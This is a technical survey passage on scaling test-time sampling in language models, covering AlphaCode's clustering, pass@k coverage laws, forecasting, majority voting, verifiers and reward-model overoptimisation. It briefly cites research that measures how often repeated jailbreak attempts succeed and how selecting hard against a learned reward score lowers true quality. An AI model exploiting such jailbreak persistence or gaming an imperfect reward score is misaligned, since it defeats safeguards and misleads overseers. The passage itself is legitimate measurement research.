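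Li and colleagues suggest that programs in large clusters tend to be right because programs can be wrong in many ways, while correct ones tend to behave the same. This reasoning fails if many samples share one mistake, such as overlooking the same special case, or if correct programs are extremely rare. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) tested the same rule on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school students. Ranking clusters by size scored 299.87 points out of 600, against 300.10 for random choice. Unlike AlphaCode, however, this pipeline did not first filter programs by the example tests. AlphaCode's filter often removed the most common mistakes before the system compared cluster sizes.

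### Results on the benchmark and in contests

The table gives 10@k for the two largest models. The validation set has 117 problems and the test set 165.

| Model | k = 1,000 | k = 10,000 | k = 100,000 | k = 1,000,000 | Test set, k = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 16.9% | 22.6% | 27.1% | 30.1% | 25.8% |
| 41 billion parameters | 16.9% | 23.9% | 28.2% | 31.8% | 27.7% |
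| 41 billion, with clustering | 21.0% | 26.2% | 31.8% | 34.2% | 29.6% |

With clustering, the larger model solved as many validation problems from 100,000 samples as it did from a million samples without clustering. These scores are somewhat inflated, because the benchmark's tests accept many programs that are too slow for a real contest. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI*, Lertbanjongngam, Chinthanet and colleagues (2022) ran 44 of AlphaCode's successful programs on inputs of the largest permitted size, and more than a quarter did not finish within five seconds.

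Li and colleagues also tested AlphaCode on Codeforces, a site with stricter tests, using ten contests from December 2021 that each had more than 5,000 participants. The contests had already ended, so they simulated the timing. They combined samples from the 41-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter models. Over three runs, with at most ten submissions per problem, the system ranked on average in the top 54.3%, slightly below the median competitor. Its estimated rating put it in the top 28% of users who had competed in the previous six months.

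Without the ten-submission limit, AlphaCode ranked in the top 48.8% on average. That figure covers only the second and third runs, which had averaged about 51.4% with the limit. Removing the limit therefore improved the rank by about 2.5 percentage points, not the 5.5 points between the headline figures. Submissions per solved problem rose from 2.4 to 28.8.

All three runs used the same samples in a different order, with new inputs for clustering. On one problem with the lowest difficulty rating, the first run's ten submissions all failed. The second run made 345 wrong submissions before a correct one, and the third made seven wrong submissions before a correct one. The shared samples included a correct program, and whether the system found it in time depended largely on luck.

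### How the solve rate grew

Both pass@k and 10@k rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of k, so each tenfold increase in samples added a similar number of percentage points. For the 41-billion-parameter model with clustering, the first two tenfold increases in the table added 5.2 and 5.6 points. The third added only 2.4, and Li and colleagues note that the 10@k curve bends slightly downwards at high k. One likely reason is that once many programs pass the example tests, drawing more samples enlarges that pool without raising the percentage of it that is correct.

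Raising the solve rate by drawing more samples takes a great deal of computation. If each tenfold increase in samples added five percentage points, solving half the validation problems would take about 1.4 billion samples per problem. If each added only 2.4 points, as the last one did, it would take nearly 4 trillion. Li and colleagues warn that costs "quickly become prohibitive", although they had designed their models for fast sampling. Their 1-billion-parameter model produced 4.74 samples per second on one of Google's AI chips. A version with a standard attention mechanism (the part of the network that relates tokens to each other) had nearly the same solve rate but produced only 0.37 samples per second. Even at the faster speed, a million samples take about 59 chip-hours per problem. The Codeforces simulation assumed 7,500 chips running throughout each contest.

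Better models gained more from additional samples. Without clustering, going from 1,000 samples to a million raised the solve rate by 11.8 percentage points for the 1-billion-parameter model, 13.2 for the 9-billion model and 14.9 for the 41-billion model. At those rates, the smallest model would need about 11 times as many samples as the largest to gain 20 points, and about 130 times as many to gain 40. The 41-billion model solved 23.9% of problems with 10,000 samples, nearly matching the smallest model's 24.2% with a million. If compute per sample is proportional to parameter count, the larger model used a little over a third of the compute to do so.

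The two largest models differed by 1.7 points at a million samples, which is only two problems and therefore weak evidence of a real difference. The general pattern still held for a later system. Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (December 2023) reports that a successor with a stronger base model needed only about 100 samples to match AlphaCode's result with a million.

### Gains that depend on the number of samples

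Li and colleagues also warn that good results with few samples do not necessarily carry over to many. They added their improvements to the 1-billion model one at a time and measured 10@k after each:

| Setup (each row adds to the one above) | k = 1,000 | k = 10,000 | k = 100,000 | k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 6.7% | 10.4% | 15.2% | 19.6% |
| Masked-word training and tempering | 7.7% | 13.3% | 18.7% | 21.9% |
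| Random tags and ratings | 6.8% | 13.7% | 19.3% | 22.4% |
| Correctness labels | 10.6% | 16.6% | 20.2% | 23.2% |
| GOLD | 12.4% | 17.3% | 21.5% | 24.2% |
| Clustering | 12.2% | 18.0% | 24.1% | 28.4% |

Masked-word training has the model fill in blanked-out parts of the problem description, and tempering is a way to limit overfitting. Random tags and ratings lowered the score at 1,000 samples and seemed to raise it slightly at 10,000 or more, although those gains are within the margin of error. A researcher who tested only with 1,000 samples would have dropped the random tags and ratings.

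Two other changes helped mostly when few samples were drawn. The researchers labelled training programs as correct or incorrect, then prompted the model for correct ones when sampling. They also used GOLD, a form of reinforcement learning on existing data that gives more weight to solutions to which the model already assigns high probability, because a contestant needs only one correct program. Together they added 5.6 points at 1,000 samples but only 1.8 at a million. The changes seem to have made correct programs more common without greatly widening the range of problems that could be solved with a very large pool of samples.

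Clustering did the reverse, adding nothing at 1,000 samples and 4.2 points at a million. With 1,000 samples, the system could usually submit every program that passed the example tests, so clustering didn't affect which ones it submitted. About 0.6% of this model's programs passed, an average of six per 1,000. The 41-billion-parameter model did gain 4.1 points from clustering at 1,000 samples on the validation set, but only 0.8 on the test set, so some of that gain was probably noise.

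Loss on held-out solutions, a common way to judge a model during training, also failed to track the solve rate. Loss measures how poorly a model predicts those solutions, and a rising loss normally means further training is doing harm. In an early run of the 1-billion-parameter model, the loss began to rise after about 50,000 steps, yet the solve rate with ten submissions from 1,024 samples kept improving well beyond that. Li and colleagues suspect that the model was shifting probability from unusual solutions to typical ones, which would make it worse at predicting the full set of solutions but more likely to write one that works.

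### A capability of the model or of the system

Li and colleagues compared their pipeline with random selection and with an oracle, pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of the k samples is correct. Without filtering, drawing more samples did not raise the solve rate. Filtering made the solve rate rise with k, and clustering raised it further. The full pipeline still fell well short of pass@k, missing many problems for which the model had generated a correct solution.

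The contest results arguably belong to the whole system. The problem setters supplied the example tests, a second model wrote the inputs for clustering, and people designed the selection rules. *A short comment on AlphaCode*, written soon after the announcement, describes the selection stage as hand-coded, with little or no machine learning. Selection also accounted for a large part of the score. For the 1-billion-parameter model at a million samples, clustering alone added nearly as much as all the earlier improvements in the table combined.

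However, selection can only find a correct program if the model has written one. Copying whole programs from the training data would not have worked, since submitting one known solution from each training problem solved none of the validation problems. The model's samples also depended on the details of the problem description. When Li and colleagues changed a problem from finding the largest product of two neighbouring numbers to finding the smallest, the share of samples that solved the original problem fell from 17.1% to 0.1%.

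Small changes to the prompt could also make rare successes much more common. On a problem about remainders of prime numbers, the model wrote 29 correct programs in 2,048 attempts with the tag "number theory" and 9 with the tag "brute force". In another test, the researchers reworded five problems to make the required method more explicit. The success rate rose between three- and sevenfold on four of them, and from just under 1% to 85% on the fifth. Such large gains from modest rewording are good evidence of a latent capability, but the new wording also gave the model part of the solution. The gains show that the model could write the program once the prompt made clear what to compute, and working that out is much of the difficulty in a contest.

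The number of samples also fits this picture of a model with most of the necessary skills. In *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson passed on a colleague's observation that a million candidates could be seen as roughly exponential in the number of lines in a program. The arithmetic is the same as in Wang and colleagues' five-step problem. A model with an even chance of getting each line right would write a correct 20-line program about once in a million attempts, and one with a 90% chance about once in eight, though real lines are neither independent nor equally hard.

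The 10@k rate is the better guide to what people can do with a model today, provided that they have tests like those in a contest. Pass@k is more relevant to what further training might bring out, because a developer training a model on old contest problems has the hidden tests and can reward a correct program that AlphaCode's selection method would have missed.

Later models also took over part of the selection that AlphaCode had left to the surrounding system. For the 2024 IOI, OpenAI built a pipeline much like AlphaCode's around a version of o1. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that o3 beat that system on the same problems with a much simpler selection rule, which was to submit the 50 of 1,024 samples that had used the most computation. o3 had learned during training to check its faster solutions against slow but simple programs that it wrote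 within the same sample.

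## How the share of solved problems grows with more samples

AlphaCode's solve rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples, but DeepMind had tested only its own system on one kind of problem. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, July 2024) tested whether other models and tasks followed the same pattern. It appeared about two months before o1 and measured coverage with up to 10,000 samples per problem.

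### Five benchmarks and up to 10,000 samples

Brown and colleagues tested two of Meta's openly available models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which have 8 and 70 billion parameters. They used four benchmarks: GSM8K; MATH, which has harder problems from secondary-school competitions; MiniF2F-MATH, where models must write proofs that the proof checker Lean accepts; and CodeContests, the programming problems DeepMind assembled for AlphaCode. They took between 128 and 140 problems from each benchmark and drew 10,000 samples per problem.

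The fifth benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, consists of 300 reported issues in real software projects. Each sample is a whole session in which the model uses tools to search and edit the code, so the experiment used at most 250 samples per issue. The model was DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, which could handle longer texts than Llama 3. It solved 15.9% of the issues with one sample and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

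The share of problems solved by at least one sample rose smoothly with more samples on all five benchmarks. GPT-4o beat the three Llama and DeepSeek models when each had one attempt, but with enough samples all three passed its single-attempt score. More samples could also be cheaper than a better model. With the same tools on SWE-bench Lite, five attempts by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80, while one attempt by GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39. These models are now more than two years old, and the prices and single-attempt scores are out of date.

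Some of the largest relative gains came from small models. Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, solved 0.02% of CodeContests problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. The 7.1% represents 10 of the 140 problems, and on average about three in 1,000 of the model's samples for those 10 were correct.

Brown and colleagues released their samples, and Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, calculated failure rates from part of them. Subtracting those rates from 100% gives the coverage:

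| Model and benchmark | 16 samples | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 66.9% | 93.3% | 98.4% |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 80.7% | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 99.2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Llama-3-70B, CodeContests | 15.8% | 28.7% | 37.9% |

On MATH, the smaller model eventually caught up with the larger one. For a fixed amount of computation, the smaller model always had higher coverage on MATH, GSM8K and MiniF2F-MATH. On CodeContests, the larger model was almost always the better use of computation, but it failed all 10,000 attempts on 87 of the 140 problems.

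### A formula for coverage

Brown and colleagues found that a simple formula described most of their curves:

coverage ≈ exp(a · k^b)

Both a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. As k grows, k^b shrinks towards zero and coverage approaches 100%. The formula is adapted from one in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that relates success to training compute instead of the number of samples.

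To illustrate, the formula can be fitted to two of their results. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage on MATH was 82.9% with 100 samples and 98.44% with 10,000. The natural logarithms of these figures are −0.1875 and −0.0157, so a hundredfold increase in samples divided the logarithm by about 11.9. Under the formula, each tenfold increase must divide it by the square root of 11.9, or 3.45. That gives b = −0.54 and a = −2.24. At 1,000 samples the logarithm is −0.1875 / 3.45 = −0.054, so the predicted coverage is about 95%.

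The measured figure was 93.3%. At 16 samples, the same curve gives 60%, but the measured figure was 66.9%. The true curve therefore has a slightly different shape. Brown and colleagues fitted their curve to many points, which would spread the error more evenly. They describe their formula as less exact than the laws that relate a model's loss to its training. It fitted worst on MiniF2F-MATH.

Models from the same family had similarly shaped curves when the share of solved problems was plotted against the logarithm of k, but the curves were shifted sideways from one another. If one model needs ten times as many samples to go from 20% to 40%, larger and smaller models in the family also need about ten times as many, although they reach 20% at different numbers of samples.

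### Why the average falls more slowly than each problem

On a single problem with success probability p, all k samples fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's failure rate on MATH fell much more slowly, from 17.1% at 100 samples to 6.7% at 1,000. If every problem had been equally hard for the model, the rate at 1,000 samples would have been 0.171^10, or about 2 in 100 million.

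Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain this by how problems vary in difficulty. If p is the chance of solving a problem in one sample, a benchmark's failure rate after k samples is the average of (1 − p)^k over its problems. Easy problems soon add almost nothing to that average. Most of what remains comes from problems where p is around 1/k or lower, so as k grows, the failure rate falls only as fast as the share of such problems.

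Suppose that for small p the density of success probabilities is C · p^(s−1), where C and s are positive constants. For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−pk), so for large k the average failure rate is approximately

∫ C · p^(s−1) · e^(−pk) dp = C · Γ(s) · k^(−s)

Substituting u = pk takes k outside the integral and leaves the gamma function Γ(s), which doesn't depend on k, so the failure rate falls in proportion to k^(−s). When failures are rare, the logarithm of coverage is close to minus the failure rate, which gives Brown and colleagues' formula with a = −C · Γ(s) and b = −s.

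In the simplest case, the problems in a benchmark have per-sample success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k samples is then exactly 1/(k + 1), which is about 9% after 10 samples, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000. The failure rate for a single problem with a 10% chance of success per sample falls faster, from about 35% after 10 samples to 0.003% after 100.

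Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions: if average failure follows a power law, the success probabilities must have this kind of tail near zero. The theory fits an earlier case where the power law failed. Other researchers had repeatedly tried to jailbreak several models, that is, to get them to comply with harmful requests. For most models the failure rate of these attacks followed a power law, but for Llama-3-8B-Instruct it fell faster. Schaeffer and colleagues found that every request in the set had succeeded against that model within the sampling budget, so there was no tail of very hard requests.

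A finite benchmark can't follow a power law forever. Once k is much larger than 1/p for the hardest problem the model can solve, the failure rate falls exponentially toward the share of problems it can't solve at all. The formula assumes this share is zero. For the 87 CodeContests problems that Llama-3-70B-Instruct never solved, the data can't show whether that assumption is right.

### Skill, guessing and the sample budget

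Brown and colleagues' results suggest that high coverage may not reflect widespread latent capability. They tested Pythia, a family of eight openly available models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia-160M, one of the smallest, solved 0.27% of MATH problems with one sample and 57% with 10,000. On CodeContests, every Pythia model scored zero, even with 10,000 samples per problem.

Guessing could explain the MATH result, because the graders checked only final answers. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, sorts 7,399 problems from MATH's training set by the form of their answers. About 56% have answers of five kinds, including whole numbers of limited size, simple fractions and percentages, that a random guess would match more than 0.5% of the time. The answer is a small whole number in 24% of the problems, and a random guess among those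 numbers is right 1 time in 21 (4.76%).

A guesser that ignored the question and divided its guesses evenly among the five kinds would be right, on average, at least once in 1,000 attempts on each of those problems. With 10,000 attempts it would solve nearly all of them, for a coverage of about 56%, and its pass@1 would be at least 0.26%. Both figures are close to Pythia-160M's. The match is partly luck, since the even split is arbitrary and the test problems may have a different mix of answers. Still, Pythia's 57% coverage is not evidence on its own that the model could do competition mathematics, although the match doesn't prove that it was guessing.

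A model that had only guessed on MATH would score zero on CodeContests, where programs have to pass tests. Brown and colleagues suggest instead that Pythia scored zero because it saw less code in training than Llama and Gemma. Their settings may also have contributed. On CodeContests they sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 95% of the probability, so a program that needed a less likely token could never appear. By the rule of three, 1.4 million failures in a row put each Pythia model's average success rate under these settings below about 2 in a million. Gemma-2B's ten solved problems on CodeContests are much better evidence of skill than Pythia-160M's 57% on MATH, where correct answers could be guesses.

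For a stronger model, Brown and colleagues checked the reasoning directly. They read 105 correct answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to GSM8K problems, three for each problem:

| Success rate on the problem | Answers read | Sound reasoning | Faulty reasoning | Benchmark's own answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 15 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| 10–25% | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| 25–75% | 30 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| 75–100% | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

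Of the 105, 96 (91%) had sound reasoning. The proportion was about the same for the hardest problems after excluding the mislabelled one. These results agree with Yue and colleagues' readings of rare successes, but they don't carry over to Pythia-160M, a far weaker model tested on a harder benchmark. The hardest group also has only five problems, with success rates up to 10%, whereas coverage at 10,000 samples can depend on successes a thousand times rarer.

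In the mislabelled problem, the correct average loss at a racecourse is $3.50, but the benchmark lists $3. The 8-billion-parameter model sometimes answered $3 and was marked correct. The 70-billion-parameter model never gave that answer in 10,000 attempts, and this was the only problem in the GSM8K sample for which it got no credit.

Brown and colleagues point out that any model that gives every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability will reach full coverage with enough samples. Their title alludes to the theorem that a monkey typing at random forever will eventually produce any given text. But a model that chose uniformly among 50,000 tokens would need about 10^94 attempts to produce one particular 20-token answer. A coverage figure is therefore meaningful only together with the number of samples, and it is more informative when compared with what guessing would achieve in the same number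 of attempts.

### Forecasting coverage from few samples

Drawing 10,000 samples per problem takes a lot of compute, so researchers have tried to predict pass@k at large k from its values at small k. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) shows why the obvious method, fitting a straight line to pass@k against k on logarithmic scales and extending it, works badly. The plotted points all come from the same samples, so they aren't independent, and some are noisier than others. A power law may also hold only at values of k larger than the evaluator has reached. In the paper's tests, the extended lines often predicted pass rates above 100%.

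The paper's alternative method fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters, to the success probabilities behind the observed counts. It also draws more samples on hard problems by always sampling next from those with the fewest successes so far. On MATH, CodeContests and a set of jailbreaking prompts, its forecasts came closest to the results from 10,000 samples, and for some models their mean squared error was less than a tenth of that of earlier methods. In one simulation with 64 problems and 256 samples in total, its typical error for pass@1,000 was about 0.2 percentage points. That was close to a best case, because the simulated probabilities followed a beta distribution exactly.

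Singh and Singh tested the same kind of curve on real data. They fitted it to the results that 64 samples per problem would be expected to give, forecast coverage at 1,000 samples, and compared this with an estimate from the full 10,000:

| Model and benchmark | Forecast | Estimate from 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 91.3% | 93.4% |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 95.7% | 97.0% |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 99.999% | 99.8% |
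| Llama-3-70B, CodeContests | 27.7% | 31.9% |

The estimates in the last column include a small correction so that problems with no successes don't count as impossible, which is why the CodeContests figure is higher than the 28.7% calculated from the raw counts. Errors of one to four points are acceptable for most purposes. But on GSM8K, the forecast understated the remaining failures by a factor of about 200 because it missed one problem that the model solved 13 times in 10,000. That forecast would have badly misled an evaluator who cares about the last few failures, such as the last few prompts that resist a jailbreak.

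Singh and Singh also proved that this weakness is not specific to one method. If an evaluator pools the results from n samples per problem, the data generally determine pass@k only up to k = n, however many problems the benchmark has. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all of 16 attempts 98% of the time, but will succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts 63% of the time. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, even perfect knowledge of the 16-sample results would have been consistent with any coverage between 83.2% and 99.9% at 1,000 samples. Drawing 64 samples per problem narrowed that range to between 93.2% and 93.4%. Any forecast more precise than these ranges relies on an assumption about problems that the model has rarely or never solved.

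### Predicting larger models from rare successes

Rare successes can also help predict what a larger model will do, which is closer to the question of latent capability. OpenAI used them to predict GPT-4's performance before it had finished training the model. It estimated how often much smaller models, trained with at most a thousandth of the computation, solved individual HumanEval exercises, then averaged the logarithms of these pass rates and fitted a power law in training computation.

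Taking the logarithm of a model's success rate makes progress on hard problems easier to see. If the success rate on an exercise rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, pass@1 barely changes, but the logarithm changes as much as it would for a rise from 1% to 100%. This method needs enough samples for every model to solve every exercise at least once, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

OpenAI excluded the 15 hardest exercises and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. It described its prediction for the third-easiest group as very accurate and its predictions for four other groups as almost as good. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The report doesn't say how large the prediction errors were. Evaluators would most want forecasts for the hardest exercises, which OpenAI left out.

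Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, published a more open test later that year. Their method, PassUntil, keeps sampling until a model has solved a problem once or twice, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts, and divides the number of successes by the number of attempts. They trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the success rate of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. One version of the forecast fitted a curve to each benchmark's average, and another fitted one to each problem, with help from the model's loss on the correct answers:

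| Benchmark | Actual success rate | Error, fitting the average | Error, fitting each problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first set of models | 5.99% | 9.3% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, second set | 4.28% | 21.3% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding | 0.35% | 9.0% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.26% | 8.7% | 19.3% |

The errors are relative to the actual rate. Hu and colleagues emphasise the 0.05% error, but the other results suggest that such precision was partly luck. The forecast also covered only a small step, to a model with 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest one used to make it. Stopping at the first success makes the estimates too high on average. For a true success rate of 1%, the average estimate is 4.7%, because a lucky early success produces a very high estimate. The forecasts and the actual rates share this bias, so it affects the reported success rates more than the comparison between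 them.

To make lucky guesses less likely, Hu and colleagues removed titles that are common words, such as "It", from Emoji Movie, a task where a model names a film from a string of emoji. On five of eight tasks that required following unusual patterns, success grew faster with model size than their law predicts. On the other three, the smallest models had no successes even in 100,000 attempts. They fitted curves to these tasks afterwards but did not claim to predict them.

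In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested how far ahead pass@k can be forecast. They predicted the GSM8K results of the largest Pythia model from models trained with less compute, measuring errors on the negative logarithm of pass@k. For pass@1 and pass@100, the error settled at about 10% once the forecast included models with at least a hundredth of the target's compute. For pass@10,000, the forecast needed models with at least about a thirtieth of the target's compute, and the errors were larger. Forecasts from much smaller models were unreliable.

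The fitted curve for pass@1 levelled off at about 14%, which suggested that more training would not take such models further, while the curve for pass@100 had almost no ceiling. An evaluator looking only at single attempts might have concluded that the approach was close to its limit.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) includes the most direct test of whether pass@k in small models predicts ordinary accuracy in larger ones. It treats extra attempts as a way to make a benchmark easier, fits a single scaling law to both model size and the number of attempts, and uses that law to predict a larger model's accuracy on a single attempt. These forecasts were generally better than the paper's baseline but worse than its main method, which combines several forecasts.

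## Choosing an answer by vote or by a trained verifier

Someone using a model for mathematics usually needs a single answer. Word problems don't come with example tests like those AlphaCode used to discard wrong programs, so a system has to choose an answer by comparing the samples with one another or by using a model to judge them.

### Majority voting

The simplest method is majority voting, which groups the samples by final answer and submits the most common one. It works well when a model's mistakes differ from one another. If the right answer has a probability of 0.3 and no wrong answer has more than 0.1, a single sample is right 30% of the time, but a vote among 100 samples is almost always right.

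Voting fails when one mistake is more common than the right answer. Suppose each sample has a 0.1 probability of giving the right answer and a 0.3 probability of giving one particular wrong answer. A batch of 100 samples will contain about 10 copies of the right answer and 30 of the wrong one, so the right answer will win the vote in fewer than 1 batch in 1,000. Yet 99.997% of batches contain the right answer at least once. Voting does worse here than submitting a single sample, which would be right 10% of the time.

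*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves the general result that the vote settles on the model's most probable answer as the number of samples grows. The guarantee tightens faster when that answer has a larger lead over the next most probable one. The benchmark score therefore levels off at the share of problems where the most probable answer is correct. Pass@k keeps rising because it counts rare successes, which have almost no influence on a vote.

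Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, measured both. They introduced Minerva, which Google made by training its PaLM models further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. For each size of Minerva, they compared a single answer at temperature zero with a vote among 40 to 256 samples:

| Minerva model | MATH, one answer | MATH, vote | GSM8K, one answer | GSM8K, vote |
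|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.1% | 25.4% | 16.2% | 28.4% |
| 62 billion | 27.6% | 43.4% | 52.4% | 68.5% |
| 540 billion | 33.6% | 50.3% | 58.8% | 78.5% |

These gains are good evidence of latent capability because a vote uses no information from outside the model. The 8-billion-parameter model nearly doubled its score on MATH without any tests or second model to pick out its correct answers. Voting also did much better than choosing samples by the model's own probabilities, which had been the best option for Codex when no tests were available.

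Even so, the 62-billion-parameter model had a pass@256 of 84.5% on MATH, so voting recovered only 15.8 of a possible 56.9 points, or 28%. More votes would hardly have helped, since 64 samples already gave 97% of the accuracy reached with many more.

Part of the remaining gap between voting and pass@256 came from samples that reached the right answer by luck. Lewkowycz and colleagues read samples from problems where the vote failed and only one sample had the right final answer. They estimated that 30% of those right answers came from faulty reasoning, compared with 8% of the model's correct answers at temperature zero. They also estimated that pass@256 would still be more than 68% without such cases. Using 68% as the ceiling, voting recovered 39% of the possible gain.

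### Training a model to judge answers

A verifier that reads the working could in principle find a right answer that appears only once. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, had built one at OpenAI the year before Minerva. They wrote GSM8K for the purpose and used models from the GPT-3 family. Their method had four steps:

1. Fine-tune a model, the generator, for two epochs (two passes through the 7,500 training problems and their worked solutions).
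2. Draw 100 samples from the generator for each training problem and label each one as correct or incorrect by its final answer.
3. Train a second model, the verifier, for one epoch to predict these labels from the problem and the sample.
4. For each test problem, draw 100 new samples and submit the one to which the verifier gives the highest score.

With the full training set, a generator and verifier of 6 billion parameters each slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model of 175 billion parameters that answered once. Cobbe and colleagues describe the gain as roughly equivalent to a 30-fold increase in model size. The verifier gave no benefit when the training set was small. If compute is proportional to parameter count, generating and scoring 100 samples with the smaller system takes about seven times as much compute as one answer from the larger model.

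A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues took this as a sign that verifiers often relied on coarse cues instead of checking the working thoroughly.

Such cues become less reliable as the number of samples grows. For the 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose up to 400 samples per problem and then fell, although more samples can only raise coverage. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the fall to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Suppose one sample in 1,000 is a wrong answer that scores higher than any correct one. The chance that a batch contains such a sample is about 10% for 100 samples, 33% for 400, and 96% for 3,200. Past some point, this risk grows faster than the chance of finding a first correct answer.

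One remedy is to combine the two methods by taking a vote among only the samples the verifier scores highest. A single sample with an undeserved high score is then less likely to decide the answer. With 100 samples, voting among the top three to five worked best, and with 3,200, voting among about the top 30 did.

The length of the generator's training also mattered. Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model for 100 epochs and tracked test@1 and test@100, their names for pass@1 and pass@100. Test@1 kept improving almost throughout, but test@100 peaked within the first few epochs and then dropped sharply, because the model became overconfident and its samples less varied. They therefore trained the generator for only two epochs. Tracking test@1 alone would have hidden the model's declining ability to solve harder problems occasionally.

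### The gap at 10,000 samples

Brown and colleagues measured the selection gap most clearly, reusing their samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 MATH problems. They tried three ways of choosing an answer: a majority vote, the highest score from a reward model, and a vote weighted by those scores. A reward model is trained to score answers, usually by learning which of two answers people prefer. Theirs ranked highly on the reasoning part of a public leaderboard, though they did not train it for this task.

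| | 100 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 82.9% | 98.44% |
| Best selection method | 40.50% | 41.41% |
| Selection gap | 42.4 points | 57.0 points |

The extra 9,900 samples added correct answers to about 20 more problems, but the best selection method picked a correct answer for about one more. All three methods levelled off at around 100 samples on both GSM8K and MATH.

Weak selection methods don't explain all of this gap, because some of the coverage may come from lucky guesses, which a verifier that checks reasoning properly should reject. But most of the rare successes on GSM8K were soundly reasoned, so a better verifier would have had sound solutions to find.

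### Over-optimising a learned score

The fall that Cobbe and colleagues saw after 400 samples is an example of over-optimisation, in which selecting harder for an imperfect score makes the true result worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how it develops in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels. Finally, they took the answer that a proxy scored highest out of n and checked its gold score.

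The gold score first rose with n and later fell, following a simple formula:

gold score = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

The score is measured relative to an unselected answer. The quantity d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones. The constant α sets how quickly the true score rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the formula from results with n up to 1,000 and then tested it with n up to 60,000.

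The formula implies that the true score declines slowly after its peak, because d grows slowly, from 1.9 at 100 samples to 2.4 at 1,000 and 3.2 at 60,000. If the true score peaked at 400 samples, selecting from 60,000 would keep 83% of the peak gain. The formula describes scores for general instructions, so it may not apply exactly to right and wrong answers in mathematics.

Random error in the proxy explains only part of this. If the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, the noise will partly determine which answer scores highest. When noise and quality have equal variance, half of the apparent gain is real. With noise of this kind, the true score would keep rising with n, but more slowly than the proxy's. Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall must have another cause, such as larger errors on the unusual answers selected when n is large.

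Larger proxies and more training data both improved the true score, but the returns from data diminished quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 answers. The best true gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On that curve, going from 600 to 10,000 comparisons brings half the improvement of going from 600 to 300,000. Collecting more preferences alone is therefore a slow way to make use of larger pools of samples.

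### Judging each step

A verifier trained on final-answer labels also learns to approve faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, instead paid people to label individual steps. They collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, with labelers stopping at the first mistake in each solution. Many of the solutions had wrong final answers but high scores from the current verifier, so the labels concentrated on the kind of error that misleads best-of-n selection.

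The resulting verifier estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these estimates to score a solution. The solutions it chose from a fine-tuned GPT-4 model's samples were correct on 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. Its lead over majority voting and over a verifier trained on final answers widened as the number of samples per problem grew, up to 1,860. It therefore gained from additional samples that did little to improve majority voting.

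Lightman and colleagues also tested all three methods on recent American school examinations and mathematics contests (the AMC), which GPT-4 could not have seen in training. Each method chose from 100 samples:

| Test | Problems | Majority vote | Final-answer verifier | Step-by-step verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
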